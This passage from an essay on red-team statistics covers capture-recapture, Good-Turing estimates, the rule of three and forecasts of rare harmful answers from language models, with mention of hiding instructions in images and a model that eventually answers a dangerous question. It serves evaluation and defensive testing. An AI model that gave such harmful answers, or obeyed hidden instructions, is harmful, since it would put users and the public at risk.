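The more serious assumption is that a failure found by one search is no more or less likely to be found by the other. The table shows what happens when this is false. In every row, the true number of failure modes is 200, of which the team finds 40 and the generator finds 60.

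| Relation between the searches | In common | Estimated total | Estimated unfound | Really unfound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 12 | 200 | 112 | 112 |
| Both favour the same failures | 25 | 96 | 21 | 125 |
| Each favours different failures | 4 | 600 | 504 | 104 |

The overlap of 25 could arise if 50 of the 200 modes are easy to find, and the team finds 30 of these and the generator 40. The developer would then conclude that 21 modes remain to be found, when the true number is 125. This error is dangerous because it makes an incomplete search look nearly complete. It is also likely when two groups of similar engineers run the searches, or when a language model and a red team both draw on accounts of the same past failures.

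If people and programs find different failures, the estimate will be too high. This might cause a developer to test for longer than necessary, which is usually less harmful than stopping too early. A human team and a generator are therefore a better pair for this purpose than two human teams, provided they don't share findings until both have finished.

Both directions of error leave out failures that neither search can find. Suppose there are another 300 failure modes that appear only when hundreds of cars operate together, and both searches test one car at a time. The overlap of 12 doesn't change, and neither does the estimate of 200. Capture-recapture estimates how many failures both searches could find, so its result depends on the description of the system under test.

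### The chance that the next finding is new

A single search can also provide an estimate, if the testers count how often each kind of finding occurs. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good developed the method. Take one observation out of the record and ask whether its kind would have been new to someone who had seen only the others. It would have been new only if its kind occurred exactly once. The next observation should therefore be new about as often as

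$$\hat U=\frac{f_1}{n},$$

where $f_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once and $n$ is the number of observations. If a red team records 100 failures, and 20 of them belong to modes that occurred only once, the chance that the next failure belongs to a new mode is about 20%.

Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, applied this to *fuzzing*, in which a program generates huge numbers of inputs in the hope of making other software crash. He ran a popular fuzzer for a week on a library that decodes pictures, and counted the different paths that inputs took through the code. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of which only one input had taken. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was

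$$\frac{447}{63{,}600{,}000}\approx 0.000007.$$

The fuzzer was finding an estimated one new path for every 142,000 inputs, or about one every minute and a half. After 24 hours, the estimated chance that the next input would find a new path had fallen to 0.0000008, and the fuzzer had found no crash. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that this estimate was also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause a crash, because a first crash would have counted as something new.

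A related formula estimates the total number of paths from those seen once or twice. With 70 paths seen twice, the estimate after 12 hours was

$$4{,}944+\frac{447^2}{2\times 70}\approx 6{,}370.$$

By the end of the week, the fuzzer had found 5,392 paths, and the new estimate of the total was 5,408. Compared with this new estimate, the earlier one was about 18% too high, which is accurate enough to help someone decide whether to continue fuzzing for another day.

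Fuzzers and red teams both adapt to what they find, but the formula works best when each observation is an independent draw from the same source. Böhme found that his estimates still usually held up well. In one exception, he used ten minutes of fuzzing to predict that inputs would reach 71.7% of the code after 15 minutes, but the fuzzer had a breakthrough and reached 83.3%. Human testers are likely to have more such breakthroughs. After a team discovers that it can hide instructions in pictures, it may find ten new failure modes in an afternoon, even though its earlier records suggested that new findings had nearly stopped.

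The estimate also depends on how testers group their findings. If each of the 520 hazardous behaviours that SafePlanner found counted as its own kind, every kind would occur once and the formula would give a 100% chance that the next one is new. Grouping them into 15 root causes would give a much lower figure. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) reports this effect in a study of text, where the finest grouping made nearly every item its own kind and the estimated chance of something new stayed near 100%. Developers who want to compare estimates over time therefore have to fix the grouping rule before they start.

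Böhme also limits his claims to the inputs that the fuzzer can generate. How often a fuzzer produces an input has little to do with how often a user would. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) proposes using reports from beta testers. If the testers resemble later users, the share of reports that describe a defect nobody else reported estimates the chance that a new user's report will describe an unknown defect.

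Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call this estimate an upper bound, but that holds only on average. In their simulation of a product with 20 equally common defects, 25 reports gave an average estimate of 29.3%, slightly above the true 27.7%. A company with one such set of reports would have had only a 53% chance of getting an estimate at least as high as the true figure, rising to 89% with 100 reports. The researchers tested the method only on invented populations, because real bug archives seldom record how many users encountered each bug.

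### From a clean run to a failure rate

Suppose a tester draws 3,000 cases at random from a system's normal use and sees no failure. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{3000}$, which is about 5% when $p$ is 0.1%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. For any large number of trials $n$, the limit is close to

$$\frac{3}{n},$$

and statisticians call this the *rule of three*. It shows how little a short test can rule out. A chatbot with a million conversations a day could still have nearly 1,000 failures a day after passing 3,000 tests. To bring the limit down to one in 100,000, the tester would need 300,000 random cases without a failure.

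The rule of three requires independent cases drawn from ordinary use of the system, and an adversary's tests meet neither condition. Suppose an attacker has 30 ideas and writes 100 versions of each, and all versions of an idea succeed or fail together. The 3,000 tests then count as only 30 independent trials, so if no attack succeeds, the upper limit is about 10% instead of 0.1%. That limit applies to the share of the attacker's ideas that would work, not to the share of ordinary conversations that go wrong.

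A clean result against difficult tests may be more reassuring than one against ordinary cases, but the rule can't convert it into a failure rate. Feng and colleagues could calculate a failure rate from their rigged traffic because they knew how probable each manoeuvre was in both natural and rigged driving. Nobody has those probabilities for a red team's ideas, so a developer who wants a failure rate as well as a list of failures has to test a random sample of cases alongside the adversarial tests.

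*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) describes a way to learn more from tests in which nothing goes wrong. A language model may refuse a dangerous question thousands of times and then answer it. The researchers, most of them from Anthropic, measured the probability that each question would produce the harmful answer, rather than recording whether it did. They then used the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of questions.

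The program converts each probability $p$ into a score, $\psi=-\log(-\log p)$. The highest score among $n$ questions often rises almost linearly with $\log n$, so the program fits a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extends it. The table gives an invented example in which the tester has asked 1,000 questions and extrapolated the last two rows.

| Questions asked | Chance that the worst one gets the harmful answer | Source |
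|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

The number of zeros falls from six to four between the first row and the second, so the logarithm shrinks by a third. With a straight line in $\psi$, it shrinks by another third with each tenfold increase. The developer could see from 1,000 apparently safe questions that a release to many users may be risky.

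Jones and colleagues tested this on Claude models from 2024, with questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the probability of failure on the worst question among 10,000 to 90,000. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true probability, as were 86% of those that went from 900 questions to 90,000. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. But the average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very wrong.

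They also calculated the chance of at least one harmful answer across all questions, which can be high even when no single question is very dangerous. In another experiment, they used the forecasts to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing attacks. They chose the better one 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the most common choice.

The method is useful only for failures that somebody has named and can recognise, because researchers must specify a harmful answer before they can measure its probability. It doesn't estimate how many unnamed failure modes remain. The larger question sets came from the same source as the smaller ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real attackers adapt and that users may put a model to new uses, but they did not test the forecasts under such changes. A new context can change the trend line used for the forecasts, and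 results from the old questions would not show this.

### Comparing findings with real failures

A search may find many failure modes that rarely matter and miss the few that are important. Checking this requires a set of failures identified independently of the search.

Engineers can create such a set by planting faults before the testers begin. Suppose they plant 20 faults, and a red team finds 12 of them along with 30 natural ones. If the two kinds are equally easy to find, the team has found about 60% of the natural faults, so there are about 50 in total and about 20 still unfound. With only 20 planted faults, however, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%, which would put the total number of natural faults between 37 and 83.

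The planted faults may also differ from natural ones. An engineer has to think of each fault before planting it, so the set will probably contain few that are hard to anticipate. Anthropic's experiment with a planted flaw is informative about flaws of that type, but much less about a failure like a queue of waiting robotaxis, which nobody can plant in the software of one car.

A developer can instead *withhold known failures*. If an earlier product failed in ten ways that the developer never published, the developer can give testers the product as it was then and count how many of the ten they find. Gallop and Bischoff did something similar in their torpedo experiment. These failures are better than invented ones because they really happened. But testers may have heard of them, and a language model's training data may describe them. The collection also includes only failures that somebody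 eventually noticed.

The most relevant comparison is between the testers' findings and later incident records. Before release, the testers date and seal their list of findings. After release, someone who hasn't seen the list describes each failure that occurs in use, and a reviewer checks which of these the testers had found. If 20 different failure modes appeared in the first year and eight were on the list, the testers would have anticipated 40% of them.

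As in Taylor's study of process plants, this figure is too low if the developer acted on some of the warnings, because the failures it prevented never appear in the records. Engineers could partly correct for this by recording situations from real use and replaying them in simulation with the unrepaired version, which would reveal some of the prevented failures.

The reviewer also needs a rule for what counts as a match. A useful rule would count a finding only if it was specific enough to suggest a repair or a test. "The car may obstruct traffic" is too vague, because it would match nearly everything that happened in San Francisco in December 2025. Waymo would have known what to change if the finding had been "remote assistants may answer too slowly when many signals fail at once."

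Process engineers have made comparisons of this kind for chemical plants, but no published study appears to compare the failures found by an AI red team or an automated adversary with those the tested system later had in use. Without such studies, developers have to judge both methods by how many failures they find rather than by how many harmful ones they prevent. Companies are in the best position to do this research because they have the test reports and incident records, but they have an obvious reason not to publish warnings they received before an accident.

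### What an exercise should record

Testers can't calculate most of these estimates from an ordinary final report. A list with one entry per failure mode is convenient for the engineers making repairs, but it makes every mode look as if it occurred only once. Testers could make the estimates with little extra work if they kept the following records during the exercise.

| Record | What it makes possible |
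|---|---|
| The conditions and values considered, and who chose them | Combinatorial coverage, and a new calculation when someone adds a condition |
| Every test, including those that passed, and how the tester chose it | The rule of three for random cases, kept separate from adversarial ones |
| The probability of a harmful answer, where testers can measure it | Forecasts for a larger number of users |
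| Every occurrence of each failure mode, and the rule for grouping them | The Good-Turing estimate |
| Who or what found each mode, from lists kept apart until the end | Capture-recapture |
| The number of planted or withheld failures that the testers found | A detection rate for failures of that type |
| A dated list of findings, with the version tested and any repairs | A comparison with later incidents |

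Keeping the lists apart conflicts with the advice to let people and programs build on each other's ideas. A developer could do both by having the team and the program work separately for the first week, estimating the overlap, and then letting them work together. Failures found later would not count towards the capture-recapture estimate, but the developer could still fix them.
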